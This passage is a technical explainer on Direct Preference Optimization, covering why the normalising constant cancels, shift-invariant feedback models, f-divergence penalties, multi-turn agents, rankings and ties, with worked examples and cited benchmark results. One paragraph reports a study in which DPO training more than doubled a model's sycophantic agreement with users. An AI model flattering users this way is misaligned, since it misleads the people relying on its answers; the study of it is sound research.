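With three responses we had to do this sum ourselves, but a language model satisfies the requirement by construction. At each position it converts its outputs into probabilities that add up to one over the vocabulary. Multiplying these token probabilities gives response probabilities that also add up to one, provided that every response eventually ends. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a response of 100 tokens, the model normalises 50,000 numbers 100 times, or five million numbers, instead of summing the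 10^470 or so terms in Z(x). DPO works with an equivalent reward whose constant is known to be one, and never learns the constant for the original rewards.

### Two facts that have to coincide

The argument needs both facts about prompt-only terms. Comparisons can't identify such a term because the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about labellers, uses only reward differences. The term also doesn't affect the optimal policy, because the policy's probabilities for each prompt must sum to one whatever we assume about labellers.

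Suppose a labeller gave C a score instead of comparing it with A, and the score reflected C's reward directly. Rewards of 2 and 12 would produce different scores. A loss that fitted the policy to the score would then contain β log Z(x), even though the optimal policy is the same in both cases.

Conversely, the constant can cancel even when the data lack information that a decision requires. Suppose a developer wants to pass a question to a human expert whenever the best available answer has a reward below 1.5. The system should answer the sky question itself if the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, but call the expert if they are −10, −9 and −8. Comparisons among A, B and C are identical in the two cases, so they are not enough to decide whether to call the expert.

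DPO avoids both problems because the information that comparisons leave out is exactly the information that the KL-penalised objective does not use.

### From the first experiments to current practice

The 2023 experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. On a film-review task with a known reward, DPO achieved more reward than PPO for the same KL divergence. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's output above human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons.

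DPO soon became one stage in a longer process. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe the typical open recipe of 2024 as imitation of good responses, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. Large-scale reinforcement learning became central in 2025. In several 2026 recipes, developers train specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then train one general model to match them.

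The open Olmo 3 models still follow the three-stage recipe, but according to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers now used DPO more to improve reasoning than to match human taste. For each prompt, they took the chosen response from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen 3 0.6B. Training Olmo further to imitate the larger model's responses had made Olmo worse, but that model's responses were useful when paired with worse ones. The scores below are for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

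| Test | After imitation | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |

Nearly all of the gain in programming came from DPO, while the gain in following instructions came entirely from reinforcement learning. No labeller compared the responses in the DPO pairs, since the larger model's response always counted as the better one. The constant still cancels, because the cancellation depends on the form of the loss and not on the source of the labels. But the implicit reward then measures how much a response resembles the stronger model's output rather than the weaker model's, not how much people approve of it.

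A model can learn unintended habits from such pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines an Olmo 3 pipeline whose DPO data included 125,000 pairs built from a stronger and a weaker model and another 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during DPO, and reinforcement learning did not remove the effect. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone led to less sycophantic agreement than training on the stronger-versus-weaker pairs alone.

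Other developers have given up part of DPO's simplicity to get fresher data. For its Ministral 3 models, Mistral AI samples two responses from the current policy and has a separate model estimate the probability p that the first is better. The loss, as *Ministral 3* (2026) describes it, weights both possible outcomes by their probabilities. In its basic form this is

−p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u),

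where u is the first response's implicit reward minus the second's. The constant cancels in both terms. The loss is lowest when σ(u) = p, so a judgement of 80% calls for a gap of 1.39, whereas a plain "first is better" label would keep widening the gap. *Ministral 3* reports that this version matched human preferences significantly better than DPO on a fixed dataset. Mistral also uses it as a final stage after reinforcement learning in its reasoning models. The method again needs a second model and newly generated text, two of the costs that the original DPO had removed.

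*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, reports that developers training models for reasoning or tool use often skip preference training when they can check the results automatically. Xiao and colleagues recommend DPO when budgets are limited and for tasks where the better response is clear, and RLHF for open-ended tasks and complex reasoning. Lambert hypothesises that DPO can produce a good model but not the strongest one, and that most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance.

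## What exactly does the cancellation require?

The derivation of DPO relies on only one feature of the Bradley-Terry model, which is that the probability of a judgement depends on the difference between two rewards. Many other models share this feature, but some that look similar do not.

### The condition

Suppose a labeller sees k responses to one prompt, with rewards r₁, …, r_k, and makes a judgement J, such as "the first is better". A feedback model is a rule that gives the probability P(J | r₁, …, r_k) of each possible judgement. It is shift-invariant if adding the same number to every reward changes nothing:

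P(J | r₁ + c, …, r_k + c) = P(J | r₁, …, r_k) for every c.

With two responses, setting c = −r₂ turns the left side into P(J | r₁ − r₂, 0). A shift-invariant model of comparisons therefore depends only on the difference between the rewards.

**If the feedback model is shift-invariant, the constant cancels.** Each reward equals its implicit reward plus β log Z(x), which is the same for all k responses. Adding c = −β log Z(x) to every reward therefore leaves only the implicit rewards and does not change the probability.

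**If the constant drops out for every reward function, the feedback model is shift-invariant.** Two reward functions that differ by the same constant c for every response to a prompt have the same optimal policy there, and so the same implicit rewards. If the probability of J can always be calculated from the implicit rewards alone, that probability must be the same for both functions.

Whether the condition holds depends on how a developer models the feedback, not on the format of the collected data. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained on a dataset in which GPT-4 had graded four responses to each prompt. Each training pair consists of the highest-graded response and a random one of the other three. The data began as scores, but a loss that uses only the order of the two responses is shift-invariant.

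Conversely, comparison data do not guarantee the cancellation. In its general form, the Bradley-Terry model gives each item a positive strength p and predicts that the first beats the second with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, note that the usual version sets the strength to e^r. Suppose that the strength is instead the raw reward, so that the probability is r₁/(r₁ + r₂). For the answers to "Why is the sky blue?", C (reward 2) then beats B (reward 1) with probability 2/3. Adding 10 to both rewards lowers this to 12/23, or 0.522. In terms of implicit rewards, the probability is

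(r̂_C + β log Z) / (r̂_B + r̂_C + 2β log Z),

and the constant stays. Deleting it gives 0.973/0.946 = 1.03 when β = 1, which is not even a probability.

The labellers' behaviour in this example is compatible with DPO. If training maximises the logarithm of the strength instead of the strength itself, the same probabilities become σ(log r₁ − log r₂), and the constant cancels. The cancellation therefore depends on how the comparisons relate to the quantity that training maximises, which can't be determined from the comparisons alone.

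### Other curves and losses

As Wang and colleagues explain, the logistic curve arises if the labeller perceives each reward with random noise from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) and picks the response that seems better. The first response wins if r₁ + ε₁ > r₂ + ε₂, which is the same as ε₂ − ε₁ < r₁ − r₂. With any noise distribution that doesn't depend on the level of the rewards, the probability that the first response wins depends only on the reward difference. Normally distributed noise gives Thurstone's model of 1927, with the normal cumulative curve Φ in place of σ.

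The constant also cancels in losses that don't come from a probability model, such as a hinge loss, which is zero once the preferred response leads by a fixed margin, or a squared loss on the reward difference. In the table, u is C's implicit reward minus A's. If the vote is for A, −u replaces u. The last column shows the value of u that minimises the average loss on this pair alone if C wins 88.1% of the comparisons, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for rewards of 2 and 0.

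| Loss | Loss on "C is better than A" | Best u |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | −log σ(u) | 2.00 |
| Normal curve | −log Φ(u) | 1.18 |
| Hinge, with a margin of 1 | max(0, 1 − u) | 1.00 |
| Squared, with a target of 0.5 | (u − 0.5)² | 0.38 |

None of these losses contains Z, but they lead to different policies. The first two differ mostly in scale. Replacing Φ(u) with Φ(u/1.7) raises the best gap to 2.0, and the two curves then nearly coincide except in the tails. At a gap of 5, an upset happens about once in 150 comparisons under the logistic curve and about once in 600 under the rescaled normal curve.

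The gap that minimises the hinge loss is 1 whether C wins 55% or 95% of the comparisons, so minimising it reveals which response is better but not by how much.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced the squared loss to limit overfitting. The paper does not assume the Bradley-Terry model, and defines the reward for a response as the probability that it is preferred to another response drawn from a fixed distribution. The policy that maximises this reward minus the KL penalty has the usual form, with its own normalising constant, and dividing one response's probability by another's cancels that constant.

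In the toy case, A, B and C win with probabilities 0.355, 0.569 and 0.760 against opponents drawn from the reference policy. Using these probabilities as the rewards reduces C's lead over A to 0.405. With β = 1, the optimal policy then gives C a probability of 0.256, compared with 0.529 under the original rewards. The constant disappears in both cases, but the two methods optimise different objectives.

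### Both responses must answer the same prompt

If a labeller compares response y₁ to prompt x₁ with response y₂ to prompt x₂, the difference between the rewards is

r̂(x₁,y₁) − r̂(x₂,y₂) + β log(Z(x₁)/Z(x₂)).

Suppose a second prompt asks for the capital of Australia. The reference policy answers "Canberra" (reward 2) 90% of the time and "Sydney" (reward 0) 10% of the time. With β = 1, log Z is 1.910 for this prompt and 1.027 for the sky question. "Canberra" and response C have equal rewards, so under the Bradley-Terry model a labeller would choose each one half the time. But their implicit rewards under the optimal policies are 0.090 and 0.973. A DPO loss that omitted the constants would predict that the labeller chooses C 70.7% of the time. Training would then shrink the gap in implicit reward by making C less likely or "Canberra" more likely, although both probabilities were already optimal.

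The implicit reward measures a response relative to the best attainable value for its own prompt. "Canberra" has a low implicit reward because the reference policy already gives that answer most of the time, so there is little to gain.

A dataset can contain such comparisons by accident. Two responses may be generated with different versions of the hidden instructions that a developer places before the user's message. Or a labeller may compare two conversations with different earlier turns, while the loss covers only the final replies. In both cases the text before the response differs, and so does Z.

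The constants still cancel when a judgement involves several prompts, provided the rewards for each prompt enter as a difference. For example, a labeller could judge whether C improves on A by more than "Canberra" improves on "Sydney". If the answer depends on (r_C − r_A) − (r_Canberra − r_Sydney), both constants cancel. In general, a weighted sum of rewards for one prompt contains β log Z(x) multiplied by the sum of the weights, so each prompt's weights must add up to zero for its constant to cancel. An ordinary comparison has weights of 1 and −1.

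### Both rewards must carry the same weight

Suppose that the feedback model multiplies each reward by a weight w(y) that depends on the response. The difference becomes

w(y₁)r̂(x,y₁) − w(y₂)r̂(x,y₂) + [w(y₁) − w(y₂)] β log Z(x).

Dividing by length is a common weighting because it stops long responses from winning just by accumulating reward. If we count each word as a token, B has 3 tokens and C has 16. The rewards per token are 1/3 = 0.333 for B and 2/16 = 0.125 for C, so B leads by 0.208. The implicit rewards per token, which leave out the constant, are −0.009 for B and 0.061 for C, so C appears to lead by 0.070. Adding the missing term, (1/16 − 1/3) × 1.027 = −0.278, to C's apparent lead gives −0.208, which puts B ahead again.

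Some methods use length-normalised losses that contain no normalising constant Z. Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, justifies one by changing the assumption about rewards. When a language model labels the data, its reward tends to grow with length, so she treats it as length times an underlying quality, and sets this quality equal to the policy's log-probability per token. No constant appears because she postulates this relation instead of deriving it from the KL-penalised objective. She calls the argument hand-wavy and says she worked backwards from length normalisation. Her loss may be a sensible correction for labels biased towards length, but the argument doesn't show that the original objective's constant cancels.

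Malladi also points out that Z(x) may not exist if responses can be arbitrarily long. Suppose the reference policy ends its response with probability 1% at each token, and the reward grows by a fixed amount per token. The probability of reaching a given length is multiplied by 0.99 with each token, while e^(r/β) grows by a constant factor. With β = 0.1, a reward of just over 0.001 per token makes Z(x) infinite. The objective then has no maximum, because ever longer responses keep improving it, and the derivation fails because there is no optimal policy. A limit on length or an upper bound on the reward prevents this.

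Huang and colleagues weight individual tokens instead of whole responses. Their loss replaces the log-ratio of a response with

|y| Σ_t a_t log[π(y_t|x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t)],

where |y| is the number of tokens, y_<t is the response before token t, and the weights a_t add up to one. Equal weights give back DPO. To find the weights, they ask the reference model which of the two responses is better and measure its attention, which is how strongly the model draws on each earlier token when it produces the verdict.

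The derivation puts the same weights into the KL penalty and leaves the reward unweighted. The usual steps then give a reward equal to β times the weighted log-ratio plus an unweighted β log Z(x), which cancels. The method therefore optimises a different objective, which penalises moving away from the reference policy more at some tokens than at others.

It also solves that objective only approximately. The usual proof rewrites the objective as a KL divergence, which is smallest when the two distributions are equal. With token weights, the expectation still uses the policy's ordinary probabilities while the logarithm uses weighted ones, so the expression is no longer a KL divergence. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendices, where they call the solution near-optimal and the true optimum intractable.

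They bound the distance between the two policies in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities the policies assign to any set of responses. If the policies involved all have mean response length L, the bound simplifies to √(4δCL), where δ is the largest deviation of |y|a_t from 1 and C is the largest log-ratio at any token. In their data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the preferred responses average 357 tokens, and the heaviest token in each has an average weight of 0.0915, about 33 times the equal share, which makes δ about 32. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. With δ = 32 and L = 357, that requires C to be below about 0.00002, which would mean that training had barely changed the model. The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee at these weights.

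The derivation also assumes that each response has a fixed set of weights in Z(x), which is a sum over all responses. But the weights come from a prompt that shows both responses, so one response can receive different weights against different rivals. The two sides of a comparison can then have different constants, and nothing ensures that they cancel.

The method may still work well. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Huang and colleagues report the following results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

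| Method | AlpacaEval (length-controlled win rate, %) | MT-Bench (score out of 10) | Arena-Hard (win rate, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.02 | 6.73 | 53.98 |
| Token weights | 60.77 | 7.19 | 52.06 |
| Token weights, without the factor \|y\| | 62.00 | 6.79 | 44.59 |

Removing the factor |y| normalises for length. Huang and colleagues suspect that this version does worse on two of the tests because it maximises the average reward per token instead of the total. These are reasons to try token weights, but whether the constant cancels is a separate question.

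### The penalty must keep every response possible

The KL divergence belongs to a larger family, the f-divergences. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the penalty is

D_f(π, π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The choice f(v) = v log v gives the KL penalty of DPO. Wang and colleagues studied other choices of f because the KL penalty tends to reduce the variety of a model's responses.

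At first sight, other choices seem to trap the constant. Wang and colleagues start with a solution in which Z(x) multiplies the probability ratio inside the derivative f′:

r(x,y) = β f′(Z(x) π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

For KL, f′ is a logarithm plus one, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the normalising constant becomes a separate term. For other penalties, the constant remains inside f′. However, dividing by a normalising constant correctly makes the probabilities sum to one only when f′ is logarithmic. In general, one has to subtract a number from the rewards instead.

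To see this, maximise the expected reward minus β D_f, subject to two constraints: the probabilities add up to one, and none is negative. The method of Lagrange multipliers gives each constraint a multiplier, which measures how much that constraint costs. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero gives

r(x,y) = β f′(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + λ(x) − α(x,y).

The multiplier λ(x) enforces the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. There is one such constraint per prompt, so λ(x) depends only on the prompt and cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The multiplier α(x,y) enforces the constraint that y's probability is not negative. It can differ between responses, but it is zero whenever π*(y|x) is positive. The constant therefore cancels if the optimal policy gives every response a positive probability. For KL, λ(x) equals β log Z(x) − β.

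A penalty guarantees positive probabilities if f′(v) falls to minus infinity as v approaches zero. Removing the last bit of a response's probability would then add more to the penalty than to the expected reward. Wang and colleagues' theorem requires that the reference policy give every response a positive probability, that f′ be invertible, and that zero lie outside the domain of f′.

| Penalty | f′(v) | Value as v approaches 0 | Does the constant always cancel? |
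|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ π_ref), used in DPO | log v + 1 | −∞ | Yes |
| KL(π_ref ‖ π), or forward KL | −1/v | −∞ | Yes |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(2v/(1 + v)) | −∞ | Yes |
| Chi-squared | 2(v − 1) | −2 | No |
| Total variation | −½ if v < 1, ½ if v > 1 | −½ | No |

In the toy case with forward KL and β = 1, the optimal probabilities of A, B and C are 0.212, 0.222 and 0.566. The values of β f′ are −2.353, −1.353 and −0.353. Each is 2.353 below the corresponding reward, so the differences between these values equal the differences between the rewards.

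The chi-squared penalty also works when β = 1, because all three optimal probabilities are positive. When β = 0.25, the optimal probabilities of A, B and C are 0, 0.36 and 0.64, and the values of β f′ are −0.5, 0.1 and 1.1. The gap between C and B is still 1, but the gap between C and A is 1.6 instead of 2. A's reward can't be recovered from the policy once A's probability is zero, because any reward for A up to 0.4 leads to the same policy.

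The method still fails even though a language model can't assign a probability of exactly zero. At β = 0.25, no probability distribution over the three responses produces chi-squared implicit rewards with the true gaps, so a policy fitted to the comparisons must distort some of those gaps. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists a DPO variant that uses the chi-squared divergence as a stronger defence against over-optimisation. Adding a KL term to a chi-squared penalty restores the guarantee, since the logarithm in f′ again falls to minus infinity.

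The alternatives to the usual KL penalty that keep the cancellation can reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The usual penalty gave the highest accuracy, 67.2%, and the least varied responses. Forward KL gave the most varied responses, but its accuracy was only 54.3%. Jensen-Shannon was close to the usual penalty on both measures.

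### Responses that unfold in several steps

The derivation so far treats a response as a single choice, but a language model produces it token by token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) rederives DPO at the level of tokens. The state s_t is the prompt together with the text so far, the action a_t is the next token, and each token can have its own reward. The Bradley-Terry model then compares two responses by the sums of their token rewards.

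Every state has its own normalising constant, because the model must normalise its next-token probabilities each time. Let V*(s) be the best attainable value from state s onwards, counting future rewards minus future penalties. At the start, V*(s₀) equals β log Z(x). At the end of the response it is zero. For each token,

r(s_t,a_t) = β log[π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)] + V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t+1}).

In a response of three tokens, the value terms add up to

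[V*(s₀) − V*(s₁)] + [V*(s₁) − V*(s₂)] + [V*(s₂) − 0] = V*(s₀).

The sum telescopes because each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only V*(s₀) remains, so the total reward equals the response's ordinary implicit reward plus V*(s₀). If both responses start from the same prompt, V*(s₀) cancels even when their lengths differ, and the loss is the DPO loss.

Telescoping also shows that comparisons of whole responses cannot determine which tokens deserved the credit, because moving reward from one token to another within a response leaves the total unchanged.

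The telescoping relies on each token leading to one known next state, which is the old text with the token added. An agent that uses tools or talks to people also receives text it did not write. If the environment responds randomly, the agent must choose its action before it knows the next state, so the equation for each step contains the expected value of V*(s_{t+1}) instead of the actual one. Adding up the steps then gives

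total reward = implicit reward + V*(s₀) + Σ_t (V*(s_{t+1}) − E[V*(s_{t+1}) | s_t, a_t]).

The last sum measures how much better or worse the environment's responses were than the agent could expect. It differs between two attempts at the same task, so it does not cancel.

Ignoring the luck term can reverse a preference. Suppose an agent has to buy a gift. Shop P has the ideal item (reward 10) 20% of the time and otherwise has nothing (reward 0). Shop Q always has an acceptable item (reward 1). The reference policy chooses each shop half the time, and β = 1. The expected rewards are 2 for P and 1 for Q, so the optimal policy chooses P with probability σ(1) = 0.731. But a labeller who compares the outcome of one visit to each shop will prefer P only 41.5% of the time, because P usually has nothing. DPO would fit this frequency and choose P with probability 0.415.

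*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) treats the agent's whole attempt, called a trajectory, as one response, with a single constant that sums over all trajectories for a query. This avoids the difficulty and is exact if the environment is deterministic. If the environment is random, the formula treats its responses as if the agent could choose them. In the shop example, the formula would give a probability of 99.9% to finding the ideal item at P, although no policy can make the shop stock that item more often.

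Developers often apply DPO to such tasks anyway. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) uses a multi-turn version whose loss includes only the tokens that the agent wrote. Leaving out the environment's text is correct, because the policy doesn't control that text's probabilities, but it doesn't remove the luck term.

In multi-turn tasks, the constant can cancel if the environment is deterministic, because the state-dependent terms telescope once the formula for the optimal policy includes later rewards. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the constant cannot cancel because it depends on the current state, but the paper uses the one-step formula, which leaves out later rewards. The problem it identifies is real in random environments.

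Shi and colleagues change the penalty so that it compares how often the two policies reach each combination of state and action, rather than their choices in each state. These frequencies form one distribution over all combinations, so the same constant Z applies at every step. But summing over steps adds β log Z once per step (with later steps discounted), so attempts of different lengths accumulate different amounts. They therefore divide each attempt's total by a factor that depends on the attempt's length, after which the constant cancels.

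Here the length weights make the cancellation possible, whereas in ordinary DPO they prevent it. However, the method has to assume that labellers judge attempts by their average reward per step instead of the total. The optimal frequencies may also be unattainable, because the environment may not allow an agent to visit states in those proportions. Shi and colleagues concede that in general no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in this kind of multi-turn environment, and they describe theirs as a good approximation.

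## Do rankings, best-of-several choices and ties keep the cancellation?

A labeller who sees several responses to one prompt can rank them, pick the best, sort them into groups, or call two of them equal. The usual models of these judgements use only differences between rewards, so they are shift-invariant and the constant cancels. The constant does not cancel if labellers can also answer "both are bad", because they are then comparing the responses with a fixed standard.

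### A ranking as a series of choices

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on until only one is left. At each stage, the probability of picking a response is its e^r divided by the sum of e^r over the responses still available. If y₁, …, y_K are the responses in ranked order, the ranking has probability

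P(y₁, …, y_K) = Π_{k=1}^{K} e^(r(x,y_k)) / Σ_{j=k}^{K} e^(r(x,y_j)).

With two responses, the first stage is the Bradley-Terry model and the second has probability one.

Now write each reward as the implicit reward plus β log Z(x). As with two responses, every exponential gains the factor Z(x)^β. At stage k this gives

Z(x)^β e^(r̂(x,y_k)) / [Z(x)^β Σ_{j=k}^{K} e^(r̂(x,y_j))] = e^(r̂(x,y_k)) / Σ_{j=k}^{K} e^(r̂(x,y_j)).

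The factor cancels at every stage, so it does not appear in the product. The negative logarithm of the product is the listwise form of the DPO loss, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in an appendix. They describe the probability of a choice there as proportional to its reward, but their formula uses e^r, and the cancellation depends on the exponential.

For the answers to "Why is the sky blue?" with β = 1, the ranking C, B, A works out as follows.

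| Choice | Using rewards | Using implicit rewards |
|---|---|---|
| C from A, B and C | 7.389 / 11.107 = 0.665 | 2.645 / 3.976 = 0.665 |
| B from A and B | 2.718 / 3.718 = 0.731 | 0.973 / 1.331 = 0.731 |
| Whole ranking | 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486 | 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486 |

The denominators are also normalising sums, but they differ from Z(x). The first, 11.107, adds up e^r over the responses the labeller sees, counting each response once. Z(x) adds up e^(r/β) over every possible response, weighting each term by the response's reference probability. The two sums differ even in the toy case, where the labeller sees every possible response and Z(x) is 2.793. When the labeller sees four responses from a real language model, the largest denominator has four terms, and eight log-probabilities are enough to compute the whole loss.

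### When the labeller gives only part of a ranking

If the labeller picks only the best response, the likelihood is just the first stage. In the toy case, C is the best of three with probability 0.665. A top-three list from nine responses uses the first three stages, with nine, eight and seven terms in the denominators. The other six responses could come in any of 720 orders, and the probabilities of those orders add up to one, so they drop out.

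Grouped judgements are harder because more than one ranking can fit them. Suppose the labeller says that B and C are both better than A, without ordering B and C. The rankings C, B, A (probability 0.486) and B, C, A (probability 0.216) both fit this judgement, so its probability is 0.486 + 0.216 = 0.702. Neither ranking's probability contains the normalising constant, so the sum doesn't either.

A top group of k responses has k! possible orders. Four responses have 24 orders, but twenty have more than 10^18, as Ma, Yi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference*. The computation grows with the number of orders, so knowing the exact value of Z(x) would not reduce it.

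Ma and colleagues avoid the count by using the Gumbel-noise interpretation of the model. The judgement holds when the lowest perceived reward in the upper group exceeds the highest in the lower group. The probability of this is a single integral:

∫₀¹ Π_{i in upper group} (1 − u^(e^(r_i − R))) du, where R = log Σ_{j in lower group} e^(r_j).

Adding c to every reward also adds c to R, so the differences r_i − R stay the same and the constant cancels. In the toy case R is zero, and the integral of (1 − u^2.718)(1 − u^7.389) is 1 − 0.269 − 0.119 + 0.090 = 0.702, as before. A computer can approximate the integral and its gradient in time that grows roughly as the cube of the group's size.

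A cheaper option is to replace the exact likelihood with a lower bound. Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, imagine k independent draws from the responses, each with probability proportional to e^r. They use the probability that the draws produce every preferred response exactly once:

k! Π_{i preferred} e^(r_i) / W, where W is the sum of e^r over all the responses shown.

The constant cancels in each factor. For B and C over A, the formula gives 2 × 0.245 × 0.665 = 0.326. This is less than half the exact probability because the formula assumes independent draws, which can pick the same response twice.

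Training on the bound also pulls B and C together, although the labeller expressed no view about their order. With two preferred responses, the bound can never exceed 0.5, and it approaches 0.5 only if their rewards are equal and far above the rest. The exact likelihood approaches 1 regardless of the gap between B and C, as long as both are far above A. Ma and colleagues had already tested the same bound, which they credit to a 2010 paper by Hino and colleagues. They report that the exact likelihood recovers the true parameters better in simulations.

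### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Splitting a ranking into all its pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did, also keeps the cancellation. But the product of the pair probabilities is not the probability of the ranking. For the ranking C, B, A, the product is 0.881 × 0.731 × 0.731 = 0.471, while the ranking's probability is 0.486.

The product treats the three comparisons as independent, so they can be circular, with C preferred to B, B to A, and A to C. In the toy case, the two possible circles have a combined probability of 12.7%, which leaves 87.3% for the six rankings, whereas Plackett-Luce gives the rankings 100%.

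Still, training on all pairs gives the right reward gaps if there is enough data. Under Plackett-Luce, C comes above B in 73.1% of rankings, exactly as Bradley-Terry predicts for a gap of 1. But the pairs overlap. A ranking of nine responses comes from only eight choices but produces 36 pairs, so the pair loss counts some of the evidence more than once. Ma and colleagues describe pairwise methods as more flexible but statistically less efficient.

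Selecting pairs by their position in the ranking is riskier. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Qwen2 paired the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest. Suppose a developer does the same with human rankings that follow Plackett-Luce. C comes first and A last with probability 0.486, while the reverse has probability 0.024. The odds are e³, about 20 to 1, so DPO would fit a gap of 3 between C and A when the true gap is 2. The constant still cancels, but the selection has removed the rankings that place C and A next to each other.

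### What the model assumes about the other options

Under Plackett-Luce, the odds of choosing C over B are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, whatever else is on the list. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Ma and colleagues note that this assumption is sometimes too strong for real applications.

The problem arises when two answers are nearly identical. Suppose the labeller also sees D, a light rewording of C with the same reward of 2. The model predicts that the probability of choosing B as the best falls from 0.245 to 0.147. But a labeller who treats C and D as one answer would still choose B about 24.5% of the time and split the remaining votes that C would have received between C and D. Fitting Plackett-Luce to those votes would underestimate C's lead over B. Several samples from one language model can easily be this similar.

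Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, connects the model to survival analysis, the statistical study of how long events take to occur. If the responses were runners, each with a chance of finishing in the next instant proportional to e^r, their finishing order would follow Plackett-Luce. The Cox proportional hazards model multiplies all these chances by a common factor, the baseline hazard, which can change over time. That factor cancels at every stage of the ranking, much as Z(x)^β does. The finishing order gives information about the runners' relative speeds but not their finishing times. Nagpal adds that absolute ratings would allow the baseline to be estimated as well.

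The Cox model assumes that the ratio between two runners' chances stays the same throughout the race. Nagpal argues that this assumption can fail for polarising subjects, where groups of people react differently, and that the model will then misestimate their preferences. Both this failure and the one with duplicates make the reward gaps wrong, and therefore the policy too, but the normalising constant still cancels.

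### Experiments with longer lists

Zhu and colleagues tested their bound on recommendation, where a user often likes several items and the order among them is unknown. The prompt describes the user or a conversation, and each response is an item's title. The table gives NDCG@5 scores for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The score is higher when items the user liked appear near the top of the system's first five suggestions, and its maximum is 1.

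| Training method | Learns from | Goodreads | MovieLens | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigRec | Imitation of liked items | 0.1109 | 0.0747 | 0.1228 |
| DPO | One liked item and one other | 0.0870 | 0.0559 | 0.0915 |
| S-DPO | One liked item and several others | 0.1181 | 0.0631 | 0.1043 |
| LiPO (BT) | All pairs of a liked item and another | 0.1252 | 0.0672 | 0.1147 |
| Mult-DPO | The two groups as a whole | 0.1288 | 0.0751 | 0.1369 |

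Mult-DPO scores highest on all three datasets. The most informative comparison is with LiPO (BT), because both methods use several liked items at once and differ mainly in the likelihood. Zhu and colleagues report standard errors of 0.0020 to 0.0035, so the difference between the two methods could be chance on Goodreads but is too large to be chance on Reddit. On MovieLens, plain imitation does about as well as Mult-DPO.

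Using more than two groups improved results further. Zhu and colleagues sorted MovieLens films into four ordered groups, mostly by the user's star rating. For a 0.5-billion-parameter model, NDCG@5 rose from 0.0650 with two groups to 0.0732 with four. The constant still cancels because the ratings only order the groups within one user's list.

These results may not carry over to chat models. A film title is only a few tokens long, so scoring many candidates takes little compute, but each additional chat response can run to hundreds of tokens, and a labeller has to read it.

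Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) address unreliable rankings of chat responses in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*. They assume that a fraction ρ of the probability behind each label may belong to some other ranking, and train against the worst case. The loss is

(1 − ρ) × (loss on the observed ranking) + ρ × (loss on the worst ranking).

Wu and colleagues prove that the worst of the K! rankings is always the one that lists the responses from the lowest implicit reward to the highest, so there is no need to search them all. In the toy case, the loss is 0.721 on C, B, A and 3.721 on the worst ranking, A, B, C. With ρ = 0.1, the combined loss is 1.021. The worst-ranking term grows as the gaps between implicit rewards widen, which discourages the policy from becoming too confident in any ranking. Both terms use only implicit rewards, so the constant cancels. Wu and colleagues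 report that the method largely preserves performance when the labels are clean and helps most when there are severe errors at the top of the ranking.

### Ties

Bradley-Terry assigns no probability to a tie, even between two identical responses. Chen and colleagues report that developers often deal with this by discarding close pairs, as Meta did for Llama 3. Chen and colleagues instead put two older tie models into DPO. In both models, d is the first response's reward minus the second's.

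**The Rao-Kupper model (1967)** assumes that a labeller can't perceive small differences. The labeller declares a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold α, and otherwise declares a tie. With logistic noise, this gives

P(first wins) = σ(d − α) and P(second wins) = σ(−d − α).

The tie takes the remaining probability, which simplifies to

P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) σ(d − α) σ(−d − α).

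**The Davidson model (1970)** keeps the Bradley-Terry odds between the two possible winners, so that P(first wins)/P(second wins) = e^d. It also makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. Writing the factor of proportionality as 2ν and requiring the three probabilities to add up to one gives

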